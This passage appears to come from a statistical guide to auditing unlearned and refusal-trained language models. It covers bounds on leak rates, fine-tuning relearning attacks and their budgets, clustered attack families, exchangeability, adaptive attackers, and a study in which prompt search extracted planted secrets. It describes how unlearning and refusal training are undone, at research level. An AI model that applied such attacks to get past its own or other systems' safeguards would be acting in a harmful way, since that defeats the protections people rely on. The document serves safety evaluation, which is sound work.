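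Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible answers, where each branch adds one token and has a known probability. Their program first compares the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then uses the difference to choose which branches to explore. Whenever it reaches a harmful answer, it adds that answer's probability to a total. Because the answers are distinct and their probabilities are exact, the total can't exceed the model's true rate of harmful answers. If the difference guides the search poorly, the total may be far below the true rate, but it is still a valid lower bound.

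In one experiment on a small Llama model, the researchers limited each method to 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers to a dangerous request, so its lower bound on the rate of harmful answers was zero and its upper bound was about 5%. The search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million, which gives someone who tries 100,000 times at least a 5.8% chance of success. This short search therefore disproved the claim that the chance of success in 100,000 tries is at most 5%. Supporting that claim would take 5.84 million failed attempts. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained certain keywords, so not all of these answers would have been useful to an attacker.

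A lower bound can only provide evidence that the model leaks. If the search finds nothing, as happened with another model at the lowest temperature, the auditor still has no upper bound. The exception is very short replies, such as a single year or name, where the auditor may be able to list nearly all the probable replies and add up the probabilities of those that don't leak. One minus that sum is an exact upper limit on the leak rate for that prompt.

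For longer answers, better attacks may provide more evidence than additional ones. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds that a model is safe as much as about 4,400 failed prompts would if an unsafe model leaked on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%.

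## Bounds for relearning attacks

An auditor can sample thousands of answers from an unlearned model in an afternoon, but each attempt at a relearning attack requires a complete fine-tuning run. The steps within a run don't count as separate attempts, because each starts from the weights produced by the previous step. An auditor who pauses training 500 times to test the model and finds nothing each time has seen only one failed attempt. Extra test questions measure the run's result more precisely, but they don't add attempts because the same weights answer them all.

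Counting whole runs keeps n small and the bounds high.

| Failed runs | Exact 95% bound | Time at 500 steps per run | Time at 10,000 steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 30–45 minutes | 10–15 hours |
| 5 | 45% | 50–75 minutes | 17–25 hours |
| 10 | 26% | 1.7–2.5 hours | 33–50 hours |
| 26 | 11% | 4.3–6.5 hours | 4–5 days |
| 59 | 5% | 10–15 hours | 8–12 days |
| 299 | 1% | 50–75 hours | 42–62 days |

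The times are rough estimates for a model with 8 billion parameters. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on several models, including a Llama model of that size. In that study, an unlearning run of about 500 steps took 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100 GPUs, and a fine-tuning attack with as many steps should take about as long. Testing the model afterwards takes extra time. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly nine times as much computation per step.

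The last column is there because papers on defenses against fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found this, and that also found outside teams had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

So 59 short runs are feasible, at least for a model of this size, but researchers tend to make very few. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked each unlearned model once, and one failed run gives a bound of 95%.

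### A failed run is a failure only up to its budget

A relearning attack that fails after ten training examples might have succeeded after twenty-five. Tang and Khanna (2026) give an example in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, although they removed a behavior, not knowledge. Their models could answer a question correctly but confirmed a user's wrong answer when the system prompt told them to please the user. To measure this behavior in one model, QwQ-32B, Tang and Khanna asked it 273 new questions three times each and flagged a question if any of the three answers asserted the user's false claim. Before unlearning, they flagged 71% of the questions.

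Tang and Khanna then hardened the unlearning by simulating a fine-tuning attack during training, an idea from Tamirisa and colleagues. They trained the hardened model twice, with different random seeds. Each training pair in the attack was a prompt with a deceptive answer.

| Hardened QwQ-32B | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| After 10 pairs | 4.0% | 3.7% |
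| After 25 pairs | 85.7% | 83.2% |

An auditor who stopped at ten pairs would have had two failed runs and a bound of 78%. With 299 failed runs, the bound would have been 1%. Both bounds would have been correct, but only for ten pairs; with 25 pairs, the attack worked both times. The number of pairs the attack needs also differs between models. A hardened version of a second model, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 tested on 103 questions, had flag rates of 24% and 28% after 25 pairs and reached 67% only after 50.

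TamperBench has a similar result for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. A weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, brought an undefended Qwen model's score to 0.56. With a defense called Booster, which they tuned against this attack, the score was only 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defenses in this comparison.

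A bound for relearning therefore has to include the budget, meaning at least the number of steps and the number and kind of training examples. For example, someone can check the claim that "at most 5% of runs with up to 500 steps and 400 examples succeed", but the claim would be incomplete without the limits on steps and examples.

A bound for a large budget may not cover smaller ones, because longer training can undo a recovery. In the DeepSeek model without hardening, the flag rate rose to 83% after 10 pairs but was only 56% after 25. A real attacker can stop at the best moment, so the auditor should test the model at several points during each run and count the run as a success if the model passes at any of them.

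### Random seeds and random settings

Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can end differently because training has random elements, such as the starting values of newly added weights. If an auditor repeats one recipe with 59 different seeds and it fails every time, the auditor can say only that this recipe works with at most 5% of seeds. A recipe that fails once will often fail nearly every time, so most of the 59 runs confirm what the auditor could already expect from the first few.

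An attack's settings can affect its result far more than the random seed does. Tang and Khanna stored the changes from unlearning in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. When they merged the adapter of an unhardened QwQ model into the main weights and trained a fresh adapter on ten pairs, the flag rate was 2.2% in one attack run and 3.3% in another. When they instead trained the original adapter further on ten pairs, the rate reached 65%.

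The same is true of the hardened model. Tang and Khanna attacked it with ten pairs under six settings, which varied the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the training algorithm and the adapter. Five of the attacks left the flag rate between 2.6% and 11%. The sixth used triple the usual learning rate and raised the flag rate to 73%, a weakness that no number of seeds at the usual learning rate would have revealed.

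To cover more than one recipe, the auditor can draw the settings at random for every run. The per-attempt success rate p is then the share of the distribution that works, weighted by how likely the auditor was to draw each setting. If one setting in six works, 16 random runs would still all fail 5.4% of the time, and 17 runs bring that below 5%. (Tang and Khanna chose their six settings by hand, so their result isn't an estimate of such a share.)

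The auditor should use a new seed and new settings in each run. Sixty runs that use six settings with ten seeds each are much less informative than sixty separate draws, because runs that share settings tend to succeed or fail together.

### Setting up the draw

TamperBench is a good guide to which attacks belong in the distribution. It includes nine attacks, eight of which change the model's weights. Some train all the weights and others only an adapter. Some use harmful examples in English, some use other languages, and two use harmless data to imitate a customer who damages the safeguards by accident. One kind of attack gave the highest harmfulness score in 14 of the 21 models, so an auditor who tried only that kind would have missed the worst case in the other seven.

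Before the first run, the auditor writes down the possible methods and the probability of each, the sources of training data, and ranges for the number of examples, the number of steps and the learning rate. Learning rates that work can differ by a factor of ten or more, so it makes sense to draw them on a logarithmic scale, where the rate is equally likely to fall in any doubling within the range. A program then draws a value for every item, independently for each run.

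The format of the training data belongs on the list too. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with running text, then fine-tuned each model on both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. An auditor who doesn't know which format the developer used should sample both.

A developer could choose the weights in this distribution to make a model look safer than it is. Tang and Khanna trained an unlearned QwQ model for 100 steps on its own honest answers to related questions, and the flag rate was still only 2.2%. If 90% of an auditor's draws were runs like this, p would be about a tenth of the success rate of the real attacks, although the model would be no safer. The simplest protection is to leave out attacks that nobody expects to work, or to report a separate bound for them.

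Some attack runs will badly damage the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when they selected only for the most harmful result, full fine-tuning could lower a Qwen model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. They therefore accepted only attacks that reduced the model's score by at most 10% of its original value. The same rule suits an unlearning audit if the concern is a capable assistant with hazardous knowledge. It suits privacy audits less well, because a badly damaged model can still leak someone's medical record.

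### Tuning makes the whole search one attempt

Serious attackers try some settings, look at the results and adjust. Hossain and colleagues imitated this with Optuna, a program that can use earlier results to choose the next settings. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials and kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74.

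As with optimized prompts, later trials depend on earlier ones, so a 40-trial search counts as one attempt. If it fails, the upper bound on the probability that another 40-trial search of the same kind succeeds is 95%. If five independent searches all fail, for a total of 200 runs, the bound falls to 45%.

The auditor could instead spend the 200 runs on independent random draws. If they all fail, at most 1.5% of the distribution works. An attacker who then makes 40 random draws has at most a

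1 − 0.05^(40/200) = 45%

chance of success, the same figure as for the five searches. For blind searches, the two designs are equivalent. They differ when the search learns from its results, because a good search can find settings that make up a tiny share of the distribution. The 200 random draws don't limit its chance of success, and only the five complete searches do.

Searching also makes lucky scores more likely. A single guessing model rarely gets at least 33 of 100 four-option questions right, but the best of 40 will do so more than 80% of the time. The auditor should search with one set of questions and test the best model on another. This is also more realistic, since attackers can tune only on questions whose answers they already have.

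### Knowledge that the attack taught

A successful relearning run can be a false alarm, because fine-tuning can teach a model things it never knew, as Feng and colleagues showed with the fictitious authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose significantly. The model must have picked up patterns that the questions share. Each author has ten questions, so an auditor who copies this design should keep all of an author's questions on the same side of the split.

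Fine-tuning also taught the behavior to a substantial degree in Tang and Khanna's experiment. They fine-tuned the original QwQ model, before any unlearning, on the same ten pairs that they used in the attack. On the questions where it had been honest, it now asserted the false claim 44% of the time. So a flag rate of 44% after the attack doesn't necessarily mean that any of the old behavior survived unlearning. The unhardened model's rate was higher, at 65%, which suggests that some of the old behavior did survive in that model.

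Small attacks are more convincing for this reason. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and others on a model unlearned on hazardous biology. After fine-tuning on five samples from data the model was supposed to keep, its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% before unlearning. The test has about 1,270 questions, so the model gained more than 400 correct answers, which five samples can't have contained.

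A larger budget therefore makes a failed attack stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed, but a successful attack weaker evidence that it remained. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information the attack may put into the model. They admit that nobody has a good way to measure how much an attack adds yet.

The most direct check is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. For invented facts, that can be the same model before it learned them. For real events, it can be an older model of similar size. For knowledge that has been in textbooks for decades, no such model may exist. In that case, the auditor can follow Deeb and Roger and test on facts that the training examples don't help anyone guess.

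### Repair, collapse and models that never forgot

Unlearning often damages knowledge it should leave intact, and fine-tuning can repair the damage. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked each unlearned Llama model by fine-tuning it on 50 documents from the forget set. For one model, unlearned with RMU, the score on hazardous biology questions rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost the same as the 69.8% before unlearning. Its score on ordinary biology questions also rose, from 60% to 77.5%. Some of the gain on the hazardous questions may therefore come from recovered general skill in biology, which helps a model rule out wrong options even if it lacks the hazardous facts.

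The evidence of repair is weak in this case. The scores for ordinary biology all move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test had only 40 questions and that the rise was about seven more correct answers. The damage to repair was also small, since on a larger set of 310 questions the RMU model answered 188 correctly before the attack, compared with 199 for a model that unlearning had hardly changed.

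The loss of ordinary knowledge was much greater in computer security. A variant called Adaptive RMU left the model able to answer only 32 of 100 ordinary security questions correctly, compared with 82 for the nearly unchanged model. The attack raised its score on a smaller test of ordinary security knowledge from 30% to 75%, and its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 25.6% to 44.2%. The original model also scored 44.2% on the hazardous questions, so the hazardous knowledge probably did come back, but the auditor can't attribute the whole rise to it because some may come from the recovered ordinary knowledge.

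A relearning attack can raise an unlearned model's score by repairing its general skills or by teaching it the material. A control model accounts for both effects, provided its own general skills are undamaged. Its score after the attack shows how well a model without the knowledge can do using general skill and the training examples. The unlearned model's score counts as recovery only if it is clearly higher than the control's.

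In the same experiment, the attack failed in two ways that are not evidence of successful unlearning. Three methods had damaged the model so badly that it scored only 24% to 27% on general questions with four options. The attack raised these models' scores on the hazardous questions by at most 1.2 points because the models hardly worked. Three other methods had barely changed the model, which still answered about 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. The attack raised these scores by at most 0.6 points because they had never fallen.

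If the auditor defined success as a large gain in accuracy, all six of these models would pass. The criterion should be the score after the attack, not the gain. The auditor should also check beforehand that the model works and that it fails the test without an attack.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has removed 500 unrelated facts about events in 2025 from a model with 8 billion parameters. A 2024 version of the model can't have known them. The auditor wants to bound the share of short fine-tuning attacks that bring back at least 30% of the facts.

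The auditor sets aside 100 facts for testing and writes a four-option question for each. The attacks may use the other 400. Each run has at most 500 steps and 400 examples. A program draws the method, format, number of examples, learning rate and seed. The auditor tests the model at three points in each run.

To set the threshold, the auditor first makes 20 runs on the 2024 model with settings from the same distribution. The model averages 29 right answers out of 100, slightly above guessing, and its best score is 38. The auditor sets the threshold at 45. A model that answers each question correctly with probability 29% reaches 45 about once in 2,000 tests. With 59 runs and three tests in each, the chance of any false success is at most 9%.

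The threshold must also catch real recoveries. If a run recovers 30 of the 100 facts and the model answers 29% of the rest correctly, its expected score is about 50, and it scores at least 45 about 94% of the time. This 94% is the share s of real recoveries that the test catches. The auditor divides the bound by s, as with an imperfect grader.

The unlearned model scores 27 before any attack, and it does as well as the original on general questions. The auditor makes 59 runs, and none reaches 45. The bound on the recorded success rate is 4.95%, and dividing by 0.94 gives 5.3%. Fine-tuning, including the control runs, takes 13 to 20 hours on the machine with three GPUs.

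Seven of the 59 runs made the model unusable. They still count as failed attempts, because an attacker who drew those settings would have failed too. If the claim covered only settings that leave the model usable, n would be 52 and the bound would be 6.0% after the same correction.

The auditor can now report, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.3% of attacks from the published distribution recover 30% or more of the facts within 500 steps and 400 examples. An attacker who draws ten attacks independently from that distribution has up to a 42% chance of at least one success. To lower that bound to 5%, the auditor would need about 620 failed runs, which would take four to six and a half days of fine-tuning on the same machine.

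## Adjusting the bound for attempts that resemble one another

Auditors who run 1,000 attacks usually start from a few dozen ideas, such as a role-play template or a fill-in-the-blank quiz, and have a program turn each idea into many prompts. Prompts built from the same idea form an *attack family* and exploit the same weakness. Many of them will recover the knowledge if the model has that weakness, and nearly all will fail if it doesn't. The fiftieth failure in a family is therefore much weaker evidence than the first. The same is true of relearning runs that share a dataset.

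Suppose an auditor makes 50 attempts in each of 20 families and all 1,000 fail. If the attempts are independent, the exact 95% bound is 0.30%. If the attempts in each family always succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 20 independent trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, had to decide which results to count as independent when they checked a fault detector for false alarms on healthy parts of a simulated system. They found no false alarms in 20 components. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gave zero in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but they based their safety claim on the 20 components and reported a bound of 13.9%. They also didn't treat the simulation's more than three million episodes as independent.

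In this example, p is the chance that one attempt in a newly drawn family succeeds. The 20 families represent the others that the same process could have produced, but not kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. If the auditor cared only about these 20 families, and the attempts within each were independent, the pooled bound of 0.30% would hold for their average success rate, as it does for a fixed list of questions.

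Software engineers have the same worry about test runs. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

### The chance that a whole family fails

To get a bound between 0.30% and 13.9%, the auditor needs a model of how attempts in a family are related. The usual model gives each family its own success rate and treats the attempts as independent once that rate is fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this model for repeated answers to one problem and justifies it with de Finetti's theorem, under which exchangeable attempts behave this way if the sequence could go on forever.

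Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same family. It is 0 if all families have the same success rate, and 1 if the attempts in each family either all succeed or all fail.

Now suppose the families' rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean p. Two attempts in one family have only the family's rate in common, so their covariance is the variance of that rate, which is p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1). Dividing by p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome, gives

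ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

It follows that a + b = (1 − ρ)/ρ, with a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

After i failures in a family, the next attempt fails with probability (b + i)/(a + b + i), by the same rule that predicts the next attempt from a Beta posterior. The chance that all m attempts in a family fail is the product of these terms:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

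This is the beta-binomial probability of no success. With 20 independent families, its 20th power must equal 0.05, so each family must have an 86.1% chance of producing no success. The corresponding p can be found by trial and error in a spreadsheet, as no simple formula gives it. For ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9 and the bound is 0.86%. For ρ = 0.5, a + b is 1 and the bound is 3.3%.

The rule of three can be adapted by dividing 3 by the equivalent number of independent attempts. When p is small, attempt number i + 1 in a family counts as about (a + b)/(a + b + i) of an independent attempt. At ρ = 0.1, the tenth attempt counts as half an independent attempt and the fiftieth as less than a sixth. The 50 attempts in a family together count as 17.4 independent ones, so the 20 families count as 347, and the bound is about 3/347, or 0.86%. At ρ = 0.5, the 50 attempts count as only 4.5 independent ones,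 so the 20 families count as 90, and the bound is about 3/90, or 3.3%.

### The design-effect shortcut

Survey statisticians usually correct for clustering with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and divide the sample size by it to get an *effective sample size*. In the example with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the 1,000 attempts shrink to 169. Putting 169 into the exact formula gives a bound of about 1.8%, twice the beta-binomial figure.

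The two differ because the design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of the observed success rate. Bay and Yearick show that it measures this inflation exactly, but they treat the chance of at least one success separately because that chance depends on the whole distribution of rates. Much of the extra variance comes from the occasional family in which many attempts succeed, whereas a clean record depends only on whether any family produces a success, not on how many it produces.

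Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is for a whole number of independent attempts. An effective sample size is usually not a whole number, and it comes from an approximation about variances. Kaur recommends modeling the clustering directly, for example with the beta-binomial distribution.

Government statisticians nonetheless use the shortcut routinely. The US CDC applies a version by Korn and Graubard to its health surveys and describes it as generally conservative. The shortcut is also conservative in the example at ρ = 0.1, where an auditor who used it would overstate the risk.

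The beta-binomial also has a weakness, because nobody knows whether the families' rates follow a Beta distribution. For a given p and ρ, a clean record is most likely if most families never work and the rest all work equally often. In that case, the bound rises to 1.6% at ρ = 0.1 and 7.5% at ρ = 0.5. This case is plausible, because a model could easily resist most kinds of attack and be open to a few. The shortcut gives 7.4% at ρ = 0.5, which is slightly too low for this case, so it isn't a guaranteed bound either.

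### A clean record can't reveal the correlation

All these bounds require a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a record without successes. If p is zero, every attempt fails whatever ρ is. If p is positive, a record without successes is most likely when ρ is 1, but ρ could still be lower.

Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that when no events occur, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is therefore undefined. In that case, the US agency's standard uses the actual sample size and requires a reviewer to check the result before publication. For the 1,000 failed attempts, this would give a bound of 0.30%, the most optimistic figure available, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it alone.

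A better source is a pilot on a model that still leaks, such as the one before unlearning. The auditor runs the same families on it and checks how often two attempts in a family succeed together. If "both" is the share of pairs in which both succeed, then

ρ = (both − p²)/(p(1 − p)).

The leak@k results of Reisizadeh and colleagues allow this calculation, with questions in place of attack families. A single answer from their NPO model leaked 20.6% of the time, and at least one of two answers leaked 29.3% of the time, so both leaked 2 × 20.6 − 29.3 = 11.9% of the time. If the answers were independent, both would leak only 4.2% of the time, so ρ is about 0.47. The same method gives 0.38 for BLUR-NPO, 0.31 for LoUK and 0.42 for the model before unlearning. In this experiment, a pilot on the original model would therefore have given a reasonable value of ρ for the unlearned models.

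We can also test the beta-binomial on these numbers by using it to predict, from the results for one and two answers, how many questions leak within 128.

| Model | Predicted if independent | Predicted by beta-binomial | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 100% | 72% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 100% | 57% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 99.8% | 37% | 60.2% |

The beta-binomial works well for two models and badly for LoUK, though even there it does better than assuming independence. It overstates the chance of a clean run for LoUK, which would make an auditor's bound too high.

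Bay and Yearick found similar correlations in a different setting. In logs of two Llama 3 models that attempted each math problem up to 10,000 times, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, almost entirely because some problems are harder than others. In a separate log from a smaller model, success rates on the same problems hardly changed across five sessions.

For pilots with many attempts per family, they recommend a standard estimator that compares variation between groups with variation within them. They warn that it can return a small or even negative value when many groups always succeed or never do, and they suggest replacing negative values with zero. Using zero would be risky in an audit because ρ = 0 gives the lowest bound. An auditor whose pilot gives a small or negative estimate should use a cautious value of ρ instead.

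### Evidence from repeated prompt sampling

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) shows how strong clustering can be. Broadwater tested four models on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0. On average, 14.4% of the answers were bad, meaning harmful, incoherent or given when the model should have refused.

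If bad answers had been independent and equally likely for every prompt and model, 63% of the prompt–model pairs would have had none in three tries. The actual share was 81.7%, so an evaluator who tried one of these pairs three times and got no bad answers would have learned less than the independence formula suggests.

Broadwater reports that a "small subset" of pairs accounted for most of the bad answers but doesn't give its size. All the bad answers came from the remaining 18.3% of pairs, and the averages imply that these pairs answered badly almost four times out of five. Since no pair could give more than three bad answers, the worst 7% to 9% of all pairs must have produced half of the bad answers.

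A beta-binomial with these figures has a ρ of about 0.8. That is probably high for most audits, because answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 are often nearly identical. One of the four models also gave bad answers 31.9% of the time, much more than the others, which adds to the clustering. In a second phase, Broadwater sampled the same prompts 20 to 100 times each at temperatures from 0 to 0.8, and many prompts that had looked safe after three answers occasionally failed.

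None of these studies measured ρ for attack families. Two prompts from the same template have less in common than two answers to the same prompt, so ρ may well be lower for families. But a template that works at all may work on almost every question, which would raise ρ. Without a pilot, 0.5 seems a sensible cautious value for sampled answers, and the auditor should show how the bound changes with other values.

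### Reporting a range

The simplest way to do that is to give the bound for several values of ρ. For the 20 families with 50 failed attempts each, the 95% bounds are:

| ρ | Beta-binomial | Least favorable distribution | Design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.60% | 0.85% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
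| 0.8 | 7.2% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

An auditor could report that at most 3.3% of attempts in new families from the same source would succeed if ρ is 0.5, and at most 13.9% whatever ρ is. The second figure requires only that the auditor drew the families independently, so it needs no pilot or Beta distribution.

The 13.9% limit also applies to an attacker who picks one new family and makes 50 attempts in it. The auditor did the same thing 20 times without success, so the limit on the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), whatever the value of ρ. Clustering does change the limit for a single attempt.

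### New families or more attempts

An auditor with time for more testing can add attempts to the existing families or start new ones. The table gives beta-binomial bounds for some designs, assuming every attempt fails.

| Design | Total attempts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families × 50 | 1,000 | 0.86% | 3.3% | 13.9% |
| 20 families × 100 | 2,000 | 0.65% | 2.9% | 13.9% |
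| 40 families × 25 | 1,000 | 0.61% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 40 families × 50 | 2,000 | 0.43% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| 100 families × 10 | 1,000 | 0.43% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 families × 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The bound falls more when the original 1,000 attempts are spread over 40 families than when the attempts in the original 20 are doubled. At ρ = 0.5, another 50 attempts in a family raise its worth only from 4.5 independent attempts to 5.2. Bay and Yearick similarly advise adding problems rather than samples when measuring a model's accuracy. Adding paraphrases is the easiest way to raise the attempt count, because a program can produce another 50 in seconds, while a new family takes some thought.

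New families help this much only if they really are separate, and their names are a poor guide to whether they are. Che and colleagues compared 11 attacks across 65 unlearned models and found that three principal components explained 89% of the variation in how much the attacks recovered. Attacks with similar algorithms tended to work on the same models. But fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like some of the prompt attacks, while the fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers differed considerably even from each other.

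An auditor can look for such groups by running the candidate families on several leaky models and merging the families that succeed on the same models. If the 20 families formed 10 groups whose members always succeeded or failed together, the 95% bound would rise from 13.9% to 26%.

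## Why the next attack may not resemble the tested ones

A bound for new attack families covers only families from the same source as the tested ones, and an attacker can use another source. Statisticians call the assumption that links tested attempts to future ones *exchangeability*. This assumption alone gives a useful limit, even without a success rate.

### What exchangeability gives

Attempts are exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change the probability of any pattern of results. With three attempts, for example, a single success must be equally likely to come first, second or third. The auditor only needs to believe that the order makes no difference, and doesn't have to know the probabilities themselves.

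Exchangeable attempts don't have to be independent. Suppose exactly one of ten prompts recovers the unlearned knowledge, and an auditor tries all ten in random order. The successful prompt is equally likely to come at any point, so the attempts are exchangeable, but after nine failures the tenth attempt is certain to succeed.

In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a series of exchangeable attempts can go on forever, its probabilities are the same as if chance had first fixed a rate p and each attempt had then succeeded independently with probability p. (The theorem doesn't apply to the ten prompts, because that series has to end.) An auditor who uses a bound on p to predict future attempts therefore assumes that those attempts belong to the same exchangeable series as the tested ones.

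Exchangeability also limits how often a clean record can mislead. Take n + m exchangeable attempts. The probability that the first n all fail and at least one of the next m succeeds is at most

m/(n + m).

To prove this, suppose that exactly s of the n + m attempts succeed, where s is at least 1. Since order makes no difference, the s successes are equally likely to fall in any s places. A clean record followed by a success requires all of them to fall in the last m places. The probability of this is

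m/(n + m) × (m − 1)/(n + m − 1) × …,

with one factor for each success. No factor is more than 1, so the product is at most m/(n + m). If s is zero, there is no later success and the record can't mislead. The limit therefore holds for every s, and so also when s is unknown.

The chance that 300 attempts fail and the next one succeeds is at most 1/301, or 0.33%. The chance that 300 attempts fail and at least one of the next 30 succeeds is at most 9.1%, and this limit rises to 50% for the next 300. The proof also works for whole attack families, however similar the attempts within a family are. The chance that 20 families fail and the next one succeeds is at most 1/21, or 4.8%.

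The limit is exact when there is a single success, as with one leaking prompt on a finite list. If the series could go on forever, de Finetti's theorem gives a smaller limit, the maximum of (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n + m) over all p. For 300 failures, this limit is 0.12% for the next attempt and 25% for the next 300 attempts.

These percentages are shares of all audits, including those that find a leak. If p is 1%, only 4.9% of audits have 300 failures in a row. An auditor with that record has a 95% chance of a success in the next 300 attempts, even though 4.7% of all audits have both the failures and the later success, which is well below the limit.

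The proof assumes that the next m attempts could just as well have come first. That is reasonable if a program draws all of them from one list, but not if someone chooses the later attempts after seeing how the earlier ones went.

### How attackers, developers and auditors break the symmetry

Attackers learn from failures, so someone who reads that 300 prompts of one kind failed will start with another kind. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) models an adversary who sees everything that has happened so far and then picks the probability of a safety failure in the next episode, anywhere between a normal rate and some ceiling. Such an adversary could keep to the normal rate for 300 episodes and jump to the ceiling on the next. Those 300 episodes give no information about the jump, so any limit on the failure probability after it has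 to come from knowing the ceiling.

Attackers also copy what works. If one prompt in a hundred recovers the unlearned knowledge every time, an auditor who draws prompts at random measures a success rate of about 1%. Once somebody finds that prompt and posts it online, everyone who uses it succeeds.

Attackers' tools also improve. The search program that Rybak and colleagues used extracted answers from a model that had given none of them when asked directly. An audit done before such programs existed would have no such attempts in its sample.

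Developers read the same papers as auditors and train their models against the published attacks, so a known attack may fail because the developer prepared for it. Developers have had no chance to prepare for a new attack in this way.

Auditors can only test attacks they can think of. An idea that occurs easily to an auditor has probably also occurred to the developer, who may have dealt with it already. The model is therefore likely to resist the tested attacks better than the untested ones, and testing more attacks of the same kind doesn't correct this bias.

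### A study that ran every prompt

An auditor who samples a list of prompts rarely learns what the rest would have shown. In September 2026, Feng and Stiller found out by running every prompt on their list. They planted fictitious secrets, each a 16-character string tied to a project name, in two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and trained the models to refuse requests for them. They used three levels of refusal training and eight secrets per model and level, for a total of 48 targets. These models aren't unlearned, since they were trained to withhold the secrets, but someone who sees only their answers faces the same problem.

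The prompts combined eight ways of framing the model's role, eight requests, eight answer formats and eight kinds of pressure, giving 8^4 = 4,096 prompts per target. The models always took the most likely next token. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the whole secret, in plain text or in one simple encoding.

Thirty of the 48 targets leaked on at least one prompt. The original models, which had never seen the secrets, didn't leak. Feng and Stiller calculated that a random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, have missed every leak in 12.3 of the 30 leaking targets, or 41%. A sample of 16 prompts would have missed every leak in 81% of them.

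The number of leaking prompts varied enormously between targets, from 1 to 722. Their counts give the following chances of a clean sample:

| Leaking prompts out of 4,096 | Number of targets | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 94% |
| 2 to 7 | 9 | 64% to 88% |
| 11 to 39 | 7 | 8% to 49% |
| 48 to 722 | 10 | 4.4% or less |

The 13 targets in the first two rows account for 10.5 of the 12.3 expected misses. For each of the four targets with one leaking prompt, the chance of a miss equals the exchangeability limit of 93.75%, because 3,840 of the 4,096 prompts remain untried.

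A method with 95% confidence can miss 41% of the leaking targets because many of them leak on only a few prompts, and the bound allows for rare leaks. By the finite-list formula, an auditor with 256 clean answers claims only that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. That claim is true for 20 of the 30 leaking targets. It can be wrong only for the other ten, which each have 48 or more leaking prompts and are unlikely to produce a clean sample. Over all 48 audits, the expected number of wrong bounds is about 0.11, or roughly one audit in 400.

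Feng and Stiller also tried choosing the 256 prompts by favoring those that shared parts with prompts that had already leaked. In a typical run, this method found 28% of a target's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice. But it missed every leak in about 43% of the targets, because it had no leaks to guide its choices until it found the first one.

#### A clean list and a leaking model

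Feng and Stiller ran all 4,096 prompts in the list, one at a time, on an 8-billion-parameter model with the highest level of refusal training, and none produced the secret. A second run gave identical answers. Sampling error can't have played a part, because they tried the whole list. Yet in a separate search, in which a program repeatedly rewrote its most promising prompts, the same model output the secret within 256 queries.

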